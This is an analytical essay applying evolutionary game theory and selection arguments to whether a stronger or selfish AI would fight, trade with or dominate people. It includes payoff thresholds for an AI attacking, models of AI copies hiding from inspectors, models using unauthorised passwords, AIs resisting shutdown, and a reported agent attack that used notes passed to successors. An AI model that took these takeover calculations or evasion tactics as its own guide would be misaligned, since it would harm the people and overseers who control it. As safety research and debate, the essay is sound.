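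Above 0.714, the stronger side does better by fighting, whatever the weaker side does. The reverse rule is then no longer an ESS, and "fight if stronger, yield if weaker" is the only one. The same is true if one species is always stronger, as an AI might be compared with humans.

People's ownership of land, factories and power stations is partly a convention based on who was there first. A slightly stronger AI might respect it for much the same reason that the second baboon held back: people would fight for what they own, and the AI could expect to lose more than it gained. The steering-wheel trick also depends on how much stronger the AI is. If people commit themselves to fight, an AI with a 60 per cent chance of winning should yield, but one with a 90 per cent chance can expect to gain 2.6 by fighting.

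The threshold of 0.714 depends on the chosen numbers, since fighting benefits the stronger side when x is above C / (V + C). If C, the loss from defeat, were 100 instead of 10, an AI would need a better than 96 per cent chance of winning. If even winning did the AI more damage than the prize was worth, no advantage would make fighting worthwhile. Nuclear weapons deter attacks by stronger countries in this way. People could therefore make restraint the better choice for a stronger AI if they could ensure that an attack would destroy what the AI wanted, though they would risk destroying it by mistake.

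### Mutualism, avoidance and indifference

Another argument against domination relies on natural history. Its supporters point out that when powerful creatures with different interests share a world, they usually settle into one of three relationships, and none of these is a fight to the death:

- Mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young alone, perhaps because they catch more rodents near the monkeys, which may get protection from other predators in return. People could wipe out honeybees but need them to pollinate crops.
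- Avoidance, in which each side finds it cheaper to keep away. Swimmers get out of the water when there are jellyfish about, and nobody tries to exterminate jellyfish. Criminal gangs are often violent, but they rarely destroy one another completely.
- Indifference, in which the stronger side pays no attention. Most people never think about plankton.

On this view, even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. A more capable AI could more easily exterminate people, but it could also more easily trade with them or find resources elsewhere, so supporters see no reason to expect the odds of extermination to change.

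That last step is doubtful, because greater strength does change the odds in the unequal Hawk-Dove game. As x rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the stronger side's average payoff from a fight rises from −1.6 to 2.6, while it still gets 0 by yielding and 2 by sharing. When x is above about 0.86, the stronger side does better by fighting than by sharing. For the odds to stay the same, greater capability would have to increase the benefits of sharing at least as fast as it increases the payoff from fighting.

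The conclusion also depends on which cases we count. Most species are microbes, insects and sea creatures that have little to do with people, so counting species makes indifference look common and harmless. But people use land, electricity and materials that an AI might want, which puts us in much the same position as the large land animals whose habitat people wanted. In 2018, the biologists Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that wild mammals make up only about 4 per cent of the weight of all mammals, with humans and their livestock making up the rest.

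People can wipe out a species without meaning it any harm. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's coastal dunes, died out in the early 1940s, after the city had spread over most of its habitat. Supporters of the natural history argument acknowledge that people have destroyed rainforest species in the same way, but treat such losses as a small part of the overall picture. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* focuses on the harmful cases and pairs thirteen ways that a superintelligence could go wrong with real precedents. A list of disasters can't show how common they are either, but it makes the peaceful examples less reassuring.

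The three relationships also don't rule out domination. Some supporters accept that an AI might domesticate people, and compare us with pet cats that no longer have to hunt for food. But a pet's owner decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it breeds. According to Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the writer Gregory Stock thinks an AI wouldn't need to get rid of people because we are so useful. He may be right, but an AI could still dominate people who are useful to it.

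Chickens are the clearest example. More than 20 billion of them are alive at any time, far more than any wild bird species, because people feed and breed them. The partnership has been a great evolutionary success for chickens, but most of them live for only a few weeks, in poor conditions.

### Cooperation as the pattern of evolution

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who studies artificial life, thinks biologists have overrated competition. In *What is Intelligence?*, a talk on his book of the same name, Agüera y Arcas (2025) argues that life on Earth has not tended to work through dominance hierarchies between species. He emphasises symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new one. For example, the mitochondria that supply energy to our cells descend from free-living bacteria. He expects humans and AI to form a partnership of this kind.

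He also points out that older forms of life usually survive these mergers. Bacteria didn't vanish when larger creatures evolved, and they gained new places to live, including our guts. In a conversation between Bratton and Agüera y Arcas in *What Is Intelligence?*, he calls the fear of replacement "dominance-hierarchy thinking", a generalisation from two monkeys fighting over a mate. He adds that he doesn't want to minimise the aggressive symbioses, die-offs and collapses that have also occurred.

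This claim is about broad patterns over billions of years, so it doesn't show that domination can't be an ESS, which depends on the payoffs in particular contests. A partner can also survive a merger without keeping any independence. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands, and the cell controls nearly everything about them. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter from Agüera y Arcas's book, makes a similar point about city dwellers, who could no more survive alone than one cell of a body could. If AI is the next such merger, humanity might survive as long as mitochondria have, but with about as little control over what happens to it.

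Butterick, in *Domination*, draws the opposite lesson from the same history, extending Russell's gorilla comparison back through evolution and seeing a series of species that each dominated those before it until the next one came along. Both accounts fit some of the evidence. Bacteria survived the rise of animals, but Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe.

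Agüera y Arcas's second argument is closer to game theory. In the standard theory, each player takes the others' behaviour as given, and the equilibria are often selfish. He says players who see others as like themselves, and expect them to respond to changes in strategy, can reach much more cooperative outcomes. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, his group's research on AI agents that learn together supports this.

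This gives an AI a reason to cooperate with others that think the way it does. Copies of the same model would fit that description well, but an AI far more capable than people might not see them as similar to itself or expect their choices to mirror its own. The same reasoning could also make a million copies very good at working together against people.

In *Golden Rule and AGI*, Chaubard comes closer to saying that domination is not an ESS for AI. He suggests that treating others as you would like them to treat you "becomes a stable strategy" for sufficiently intelligent agents that interact over time. But an agent that follows this rule whatever others do is a dove, and a single hawk can invade a population of doves. The claim is more plausible if agents treat others well only as long as others do the same, but then they must be able to punish those who don't.

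*Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism* also favours partnership and questions whether one side can keep permanent control, since AI systems will become indispensable and hard to understand. Yet it lists "de facto godlike dominance" as a possible result, alongside conflict and partnership.

### Repetition and the victim's survival

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the best-known case for cooperation between selfish players. Around 1980, he invited researchers to submit computer programs to a tournament. In any single round of the game, each player did better by cheating, but both did better if neither cheated than if both did. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated at first and then did whatever its opponent had done in the previous round. It also won a second, larger tournament. A program that cheated gained in that round but lost future cooperation.

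Cooperation is not an evolutionarily stable strategy in the strict sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no fixed rule is evolutionarily stable in Axelrod's repeated game when another round is likely enough, because some combination of rare alternatives can always spread. Cooperation can still last a long time in practice.

For an AI stronger than humanity, there is a more basic problem. Tit for Tat works only against an opponent that will still be around to retaliate. The Hawk-Dove game can show how much this matters. Suppose two sides share the prize peacefully and get 2 each per round, with a probability w that there will be another round. One side considers attacking by surprise, which would bring it the whole prize of 4. If the victim survives with its strength intact, it will fight for the prize in every later round, so the attacker does best to yield and gets nothing more.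 If the victim doesn't survive, the attacker gets 4 in every later round. With a probability s that the victim survives, peace is the better choice if

w × s ≥ 0.5

If the victim is certain to survive, a 50 per cent chance of another round is enough to keep the peace. If the victim has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of another round must be at least 56 per cent for peace to hold. If the victim's chance of surviving is below a half, peace is never the better choice, no matter how long the two sides expect to deal with each other.

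In this model, a more patient AI is more peaceful towards victims that would survive an attack and more dangerous to those that wouldn't. If the victim has a 20 per cent chance of surviving and the chance of another round is 50 per cent, an attacker expects a total of 7.2 from attacking and 4 from peace. If the chance of another round is 99 per cent, it expects about 321 from attacking and 200 from peace. The advantage of attacking is larger because the attacker would enjoy the spoils for much longer.

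The model leaves out anything the victim produces. If people made things an AI wanted, killing them would end the supply, and economists have studied when that is reason enough for restraint. Countries with nuclear weapons instead deter attacks by being able to retaliate. They hide some of their missiles in submarines so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. To deter an AI in a similar way, people would need power stations, communications and weapons that it couldn't reach, and it would have to know that they had them.

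### Coalitions of the weak

An ESS is safe against rare alternatives, but it can fail when many individuals change their behaviour together. At x = 0.6, the rules "the stronger side fights" and "the weaker side fights" are both stable. If everyone follows one of these rules and is equally likely to be the stronger or weaker side, the second rule does better once about 64 per cent have adopted it. If people switched to it one by one, the early ones would lose badly and give up, but if two-thirds switched on the same day, the rest would do best to follow.

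The weak can also unite against the strong. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that hunter-gatherer bands stay fairly equal because their members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They ridicule him, then ignore his orders, and may expel or even kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group dominates the would-be leader. In his view, people still want to dominate others, but most of them care more about not being dominated themselves.

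A coalition can deter a bully who is much stronger than any of its members. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and the bully is five times as strong as anyone else. Against one opponent, he wins five times out of six, so he gains by fighting. Against two together, he wins five times out of seven, or 71.4 per cent of the time, which is exactly the break-even point. Against three, his chance drops to 62.5 per cent, so he should back down.

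By the same reasoning, an AI would need to be more than 2.5 times as strong as all the people who might unite against it before it would gain on average from fighting them. An AI only 1.5 times as strong as all humans combined would have a 60 per cent chance of winning, but would still lose on average by fighting. This threshold assumes that chances of winning are proportional to strength, but in many conflicts a small advantage counts for more. If the chances depended on the square of each side's strength, the AI would need to be only about 1.6 times as strong.

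Coalitions are hard to organise because each member risks injury while everyone shares the benefit, so each would like the others to do the fighting. Hunter-gatherers solve this problem in groups small enough for everyone to know who helped. They also have weapons, which make even a weak person dangerous, and their targets have to sleep. An AI with copies in many places can watch around the clock, and it may be able to read people's messages as they organise. It could also pay some of them to stay out.

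If other AIs joined the human side, the strongest of them might turn on its partners after the victory, as the Spaniards did in Mexico. The bands Boehm describes guard against this by distrusting any successful leader and resisting anyone who gives too many orders. People would have to be just as wary of an AI that had saved them, when they were most grateful to it and most dependent on it.

### A single ruler

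An ESS is defined for a population whose members vary, compete repeatedly and become more or less common according to how well they do. If one AI controlled the world, there might be no such population, in which case the concept would not apply to its rule.

People disagree about whether there will be one superintelligent AI or many competing ones. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say the idea of a single, titanic mind is almost certainly wrong, and they expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier evolutionary transitions. *The Second Superintelligence* doubts that superintelligent companies would keep competing as companies do today. If there are many AIs, the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy becomes useful again, but the contests that matter most may be between AIs. The winners may be kind or ruthless towards people,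 depending on what that competition rewards.

Without competitors, an AI's rule could last longer than any evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). An AI with enough control can stop alternatives from appearing, for example by checking every copy of itself for changes and preventing people from building new AIs. But its rule would be more fragile in one respect, because nothing would correct an error that spread to all its copies, whereas selection weeds out harmful changes in a population at an ESS.

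Some people doubt that any ruler could stay in control forever, because its subjects would adapt. Gazelles get better at escaping as cheetahs get faster, and bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. An AI that kept its goals and methods fixed would eventually face people who had found its weaknesses. If it kept changing in response, it might stay in power, but its goals might change too, in which case it would no longer be the same ruler in any important sense.

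The second half of that dilemma assumes that an AI can't change its methods without changing its goals. People often change their tactics without changing what they want, and an AI that valued its goals would have a reason to protect them as it learned. The first half depends on how fast people and the AI adapt. A human generation takes about 25 years. If an AI improved itself every three months, it would go through 100 versions in that time. People can adapt much faster through ideas than through genes, but they would have to share those ideas without the AI finding out.

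Adaptation may also never produce a stable outcome. In an appendix to the paper by Maynard Smith, the mathematician John Haigh proved that some games with three strategies have no ESS. When researchers simulated a population playing such a game, the population kept cycling without settling down. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example, since each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. Struggles between AIs, or between AIs and people, could also cycle, with each ruler giving way to the next. People could return to power in such a cycle only if some of them had survived with the means to regain it.

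## Whether competition will select for selfish AI

The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy describes where a population can settle, but not whether AI development works like an evolving population or which traits it would favour before settling. Companies and users already drop some models and adopt others every month. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that this process will favour selfish AI even if nobody wants it to. His critics reply that people shape AI through their choices, much as breeders shape dogs.

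### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. These conditions don't require genes, so they can also hold for languages or software.

AI models differ in their design, their training and the limits their users set. They inherit traits from earlier models because developers can copy a model's weights exactly and train the copy further. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses the methods and data behind earlier ones. Models reproduce by being adopted, because when more firms use a model, more copies of it run, its developer has more money to build a successor, and rivals have more reason to imitate it.

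George Price, who helped to introduce the ESS, also found an equation for how a trait spreads:

change in average z = (Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)) / average w

Here z measures the trait in each variant, and w is the number of copies the variant leaves in the next generation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. It doesn't depend on why they leave more, so a useless or harmful trait can spread alongside a useful one. E is the average across the population, and Δz is how much the trait changes during copying. AI developers can change a trait at that stage by retraining a model before releasing the next version.

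### Why Hendrycks expects selfishness

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, and this behaviour can spread without malice.

This definition of selfishness is so broad that it might include a tractor that puts farmhands out of work. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on his reasons for expecting AI to have more dangerous traits, such as deception.

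He starts with automation. Suppose a company's AI writes successful advertisements for a year. The company stops checking them, gives the AI broader goals, and eventually lets it spend money and hire people. Competitors that still have a person approve everything fall behind. Armies face similar pressure from their rivals.

Competition also favors AIs with weaker rules. An AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. A model that exaggerates its own usefulness may sell better than an honest one, and a firm will keep a model longer if removing it would disrupt the business. For these reasons, Hendrycks expects models that deceive people and gain influence to spread. One responsible developer can't prevent this if less careful rivals win its customers.

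Evolution has also produced generosity. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with hungry companions. But Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms usually credited for such generosity won't benefit people much. Animals help those who can return the favour, their relatives, or members of their group. He expects people to have little to offer a far more capable AI, and AIs to be more closely related to one another than to people. The same mechanisms could then make AIs loyal to each other and hostile to people.

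He proposes several remedies:

- Developers should design training rewards with fewer loopholes. An AI could also simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote, so that no single theory controls it.
- An artificial conscience, separate from the rest of the agent, could block harmful actions. Researchers should also learn to inspect a model's internal workings, because it may behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's cars did this when their software cut emissions for official inspections.
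- Governments should regulate AI, and cooperative AIs could band together against those that exploit others, much as Boehm's hunter-gatherers did against bullies.

Hendrycks thinks each remedy has flaws and hopes that combining several will make up for them. But if a remedy makes a model slower or less useful, competition will also discourage developers from using it, unless they all have to.

### A small advantage over many months

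Suppose two models do office work. The careful model asks before using an account that nobody has given it access to. The bold model uses any password it finds, so it finishes slightly more jobs. Firms see only the finished work, and each month the number of bold copies grows by 10 per cent relative to the careful ones. If the bold model starts with a tenth of the market, then after n months

bold copies / careful copies = (1/9) × 1.1^n

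The last column of the table shows what happens if owners or regulators also withdraw a fifth of the bold copies each month.

| Month | Bold model's share if nobody checks | Its share if people withdraw a fifth each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 24 | 52% | 0.5% |
| 36 | 77% | 0.1% |
| 48 | 92% | 0.02% |

After four years without checks, nearly all firms have a model that breaks into accounts, though none wanted one. The trait stops spreading if people withdraw more than about 9 per cent of the bold copies each month, or retrain that many to be careful. Whether it spreads depends on whether people notice it and mind it enough to give up the extra work the bold copies do.

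### Dogs and wolves

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. These conditions cover any selection, including a breeder's, but he bases his prediction of selfishness on blind selection, in which nobody chooses and whatever gets itself copied spreads.

Dogs descend from wolves, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Other breeds are aggressive because their breeders wanted fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, but AI models are fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to build and release.

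Most customers and regulators want models that do as they are told, so current development may favour compliance. But domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army that selected AIs for their ability to kill would also be domesticating them.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In most animals, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers instead borrow from competitors, make large changes to their systems and have some idea of what a change will do. In terms of Price's equation, much of the change therefore happens during copying, where people can steer it.

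They don't think market competition has to undermine this control. Flying and nuclear power both became safer while companies competed, and Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But airline passengers have an obvious reason to care about crashes, whereas the bold model mainly harms the owners of the accounts it breaks into, who don't choose which model the firm uses.

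AI also has many more uses than a nuclear reactor, and engineers understand how it works less well than they understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich accept that these differences make AI harder to regulate, but deny that they make selection blind. Plant breeders selected for the traits they wanted for millennia without understanding genetics, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

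The potatoes show a weakness in the analogy, because breeders can produce harmful traits they never chose. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, for example, and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Human selection protects people only from traits that the selectors notice and dislike. Still, Hendrycks has to explain why unwanted traits would build up into selfishness without developers correcting them.

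### When selfish AI could evolve

Boudry and Friederich agree that selfish AI could evolve if systems copied themselves without human supervision, the copies varied, and they competed for computing time or money over many generations. The survivors might fiercely resist being switched off. Someone could release such systems by mistake or set up the contest deliberately. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army running such a contest in a walled park, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners get to make new robots.

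Unlike a feral animal, an AI that escaped human control might not undergo blind selection, because it could plan its own successors. That would be little comfort to people, since the AI would choose its successors' traits for its own purposes.

An AI might also fool its breeders by hiding selfish aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so natural selection can't have made it selfish. But in animals too, mutation creates new traits and selection only determines which ones spread. Training could accidentally produce a selfish model, and selection could then preserve it because it hides its aims well.

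### Danger below human intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. They define this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve (quoted in New England Skeptical Society, 2026).

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that evolving AI could be dangerous well below human-level intelligence. Its example is rabies, which has five genes and no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects. The virus can make a dog aggressive, for instance, and so spread through the dog's bite. An AI that copied itself efficiently could likewise harm people without understanding them, and it would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

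Experiments with digital organisms show that competition can select for selfish behaviour even in programs with very little intelligence. In Tierra, a simulated world from around 1990, short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions, but parasites with only about 45 soon evolved and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code.

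Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also distinguish human breeding from uncontrolled evolution, which they call the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. But they doubt that AI's breeders can stay in control. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control farm animals because they have more of it.

Incomplete control can also make the problem worse, as when antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. In the office example, suppose a tenth of the bold copies hide what they do, so people withdraw only 2 per cent of these hidden copies each month. The hidden copies then grow by 7.8 per cent a month relative to the careful ones. They start with 1 per cent of the market and hold half of it after five years, while the bold copies that don't hide almost disappear. This assumes that the inspectors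 never improve their methods.

AI could also evolve much faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design. The three researchers therefore want people to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, their proposals include treating model variants as genetic material and making deception a disadvantage in selection.

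### Boudry's response

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that feral AI would be dangerous and thinks it will probably appear one day. It would be hard to eliminate. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he gives the example of smallpox, the only human disease people have eradicated. But he doesn't think current AI development is close to blind selection.

The disagreement is clearest over the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce altered versions of themselves. Müller and his colleagues see it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people choose the coding tests the agents have to do well on, so people are still breeding them.

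His critics also point to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Advertisers may select for models that hold attention, and criminals for models that can get past filters. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers and dog owners who bred animals without a central plan. He argues that their different tastes pull AI in different directions, making it less likely that one selfish type will take over. This is persuasive where tastes differ, but if nearly every buyer wants more work done with fewer interruptions, their separate choices favour the same kind of model.

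Boudry denies that greater cognitive ability makes AI harder to control. Chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without trying to escape. But a chess program only chooses moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can use passwords and run code.

Even if some AI escaped, he expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses, which have never produced a truly catastrophic outcome. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and obedient AIs could hunt the feral ones. He accepts that humans are an exception, because our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AI would differ because it would face other AIs, not just less intelligent animals. His argument therefore depends on the defending AIs being capable enough and staying on our side.

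Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers judge complex AI mainly by its behaviour, so they can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour for thousands of years. But a developer may release a million copies of a misjudged model, whereas misjudging a dog leaves a breeder with one dangerous animal.

They also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that caution can also cause harm, and blames opposition to nuclear energy for many deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

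### Where the three positions differ

| | Hendrycks | Boudry and Friederich | Müller, Steels and Szathmáry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Competing firms, armies and users, with AIs taking over more of the choices | Developers, customers and regulators, unless AI escapes their control | People for now, but nobody in particular if AI starts to reproduce freely |
| What counts as success? | Being adopted, copied or imitated | Meeting human demands, usually including obedience | High test scores under human control, and survival and spread outside it |
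| Do copies vary? | Yes, through different designs, goals and custom versions | Yes, but people direct many of the changes | Yes, and AI could produce and pass on useful changes very quickly |

All three accept that blind selection would be dangerous. Hendrycks thinks market competition is close enough to blind selection to produce selfish AI, while Boudry and Friederich think human choices make a decisive difference. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept the distinction between blind selection and human choice, but expect human choices to lose their effect as AI becomes more capable. The bold office model fits none of these positions perfectly, because people choose it without choosing the trait that makes it dangerous.

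### Evidence from AI development in 2026

AI systems can now copy themselves in experiments. Müller and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which systems did so without being explicitly told to, and by Air and colleagues (2026), in which models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this ability did not evolve. Exact copies also lack the variation that selection requires. But an agent could pass on different notes, instructions or tools to copies with the same weights.

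The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did something like this when they left notes for one another and successors carried on the work. They were not feral, because OpenAI still controlled which models ran. The attack is better evidence that human selection can go wrong, since OpenAI's training had rewarded an agent for going out of bounds and so had in effect selected for a trait the developers didn't want.

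Boudry, however, notes that companies retrain models that misbehave and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Competition can therefore reward safer AI when safety is visible. Alignment scores are less informative about a trait that a model hides during testing.

More people can now adapt agents for themselves. OpenClaw, a tool for running AI agents with lasting memory, appeared in late 2025. By early 2026, it had 240,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*. Stars are like bookmarks, so they show interest in the tool rather than how many copies exist. People who install such tools also choose what to run, so selection here is breeding by many people rather than a blind process.

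In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI system has become too capable of evolving. Such a test could count the copies that start without a person's approval, check whether their differences pass to later copies, and measure whether those differences help them spread. Finding that selfish traits spread among copies nobody had approved would support Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, while finding that they spread among models people had knowingly chosen would support Hendrycks.

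## When a stronger AI would gain more by trading than by taking

A selfish AI could sometimes gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, because trade would let it keep getting what they make for years instead of only what they have now. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why some bandits settle down and become kings. Whether this incentive would protect people from a far stronger AI depends mainly on whether they make anything the AI couldn't get more easily without them.

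### Why both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a game between humanity and a misaligned AI in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Switching the AI off or retraining it counts as an attack, so a company that replaces an old model with a better one is an attacker.

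| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in such games, but this one can't be repeated because the loser is unable to play again.

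The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They are based on the assumption that striking first is much better than having to defend, which would be wrong if the victim could retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein trace the danger partly to the law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone bears the risk that the first AI will fight back. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects its owner to switch it off. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. Because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense, the AI would have reason to doubt that people would honour it for long.

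The game changes if the two sides already depend on each other. Suppose the AI needs people to repair its data centres, people get much of their income from its work, and a fight would wreck both. Peace might then be worth 4,000 to each side. If only one side attacked, the attacker would get 3,000 if it was the AI or 2,000 if it was people, and the other side would get nothing. If both attacked, each would get 500. Neither side would gain by attacking if it expected the other to keep the peace. But the AI would do better to attack if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that people were about to, and people would do better to attack if they thought the chance of an attack by the AI was above 80 per cent.

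Weaker trade ties may not be enough to keep the peace. If an unopposed attack is worth 4,000 to the AI and peace only 3,500, the AI will attack. People might prefer peace, but they will attack too, because they can see that the AI will.

A real AI would also face many companies and governments, not a single humanity. One government might make a deal with it while another tried to destroy it. If there were several AIs, each would face the risk that a rival would attack people first and take everything.

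### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

No court could enforce a promise of peace between people and an AI, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore want courts to enforce much smaller deals. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

They would give AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. If an AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate whatever it earned. If it couldn't sue, its customers could threaten to destroy it instead of paying.

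In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, trade has brought in more than an attack would have.

This sum gives later gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would just mean more deals were needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of deals would be enough. If each deal counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. To beat an attack, each deal must count for more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. Frequent trade would solve this. An AI that values next year's gains at three-quarters of this year's would need only about 480 deals a year, which is few for a whole economy.

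But trade doesn't remove the fear of a first strike. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total. If one side attacks, the other still gets nothing by trading, but gets 1,000 by attacking too. Each side should therefore trade only if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that clear laws would help by giving both sides a reason to expect peace.

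Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involves one side that could easily overpower the other. Trade also did not prevent Britain and Germany, which were major trading partners, from going to war in 1914.

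Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of beating humanity but would risk a lot by trying. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They would also deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, because a sudden gain in strength could make an attack more attractive than trade.

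### Why the two sides may fail to agree

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks why people and AI might fight when both would be better off with a deal. He uses a standard model of war in which fighting destroys part of what is at stake and the winner takes the rest.

Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of them. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 from fighting, and people expect 8. Any peaceful split that gives people between 8 and 28 is better for both sides than war. A deal is therefore possible, but the stronger AI would get most of the resources even without a war.

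The deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has a 90 per cent chance and people think they have a 50 per cent chance, the AI won't accept less than 72 and people won't accept less than 40. Those minimums add up to 112, which is more than the 100 available.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common. People and AI have never fought a war, and exam scores are weak evidence of who would win one. People may also assume that an AI will always be docile. Each side has reason to bluff and can find it hard to prove its real strength without losing it. For instance, if an AI revealed a flaw in the software that runs power stations, engineers would fix it.

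A deal can also fail because neither side can trust the other to keep it, especially when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI and people have 100 to divide each year, or 80 if they have fought a war. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. If people fight now, they expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 in each year, or 112 in total. If they wait, the AI can limit them to 0.1 × 80 = 8 next year. Even if it gave them all 100 this year, their total would be 108, less than they expect from fighting now.

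People would accept peace if the AI gave them 100 now and 13 next year. The AI would still get 87, while a war now would bring it only 48. But next year the AI would have no reason to give them more than 8, and nobody would be able to force it to. People would therefore do better to attack while they can. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason.

An off switch raises the same problem, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker at once and can no longer insist on the rest of the bargain. An AI's right to improve itself is just as hard to negotiate, since even limited improvement would shift power towards the AI.

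Once a war between humans and an AI has started, the two sides may also struggle to keep it limited. Countries at war sometimes stop at a coastline or avoid nuclear weapons because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so there may be no obvious limit that applies to both sides.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and letting AIs take part in democratic politics. Like the game with Salib, his model covers AIs roughly as powerful as people. He points out that people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill, because they lose almost nothing by stepping on it.

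### What protects people as they grow weaker

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers a much stronger AI. He assumes that it does not care about human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. He then removes people's defences one at a time.

At first, people can still punish theft by fining the AI, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished, so it will trade if it expects punishment. People will punish a theft only if they would lose less by doing so than by letting it go. If they would lose 5 from a theft and 8 from punishing it, they will put up with it. An AI might exploit this by stealing many small amounts, though people could punish early thefts at a loss to discourage later ones.

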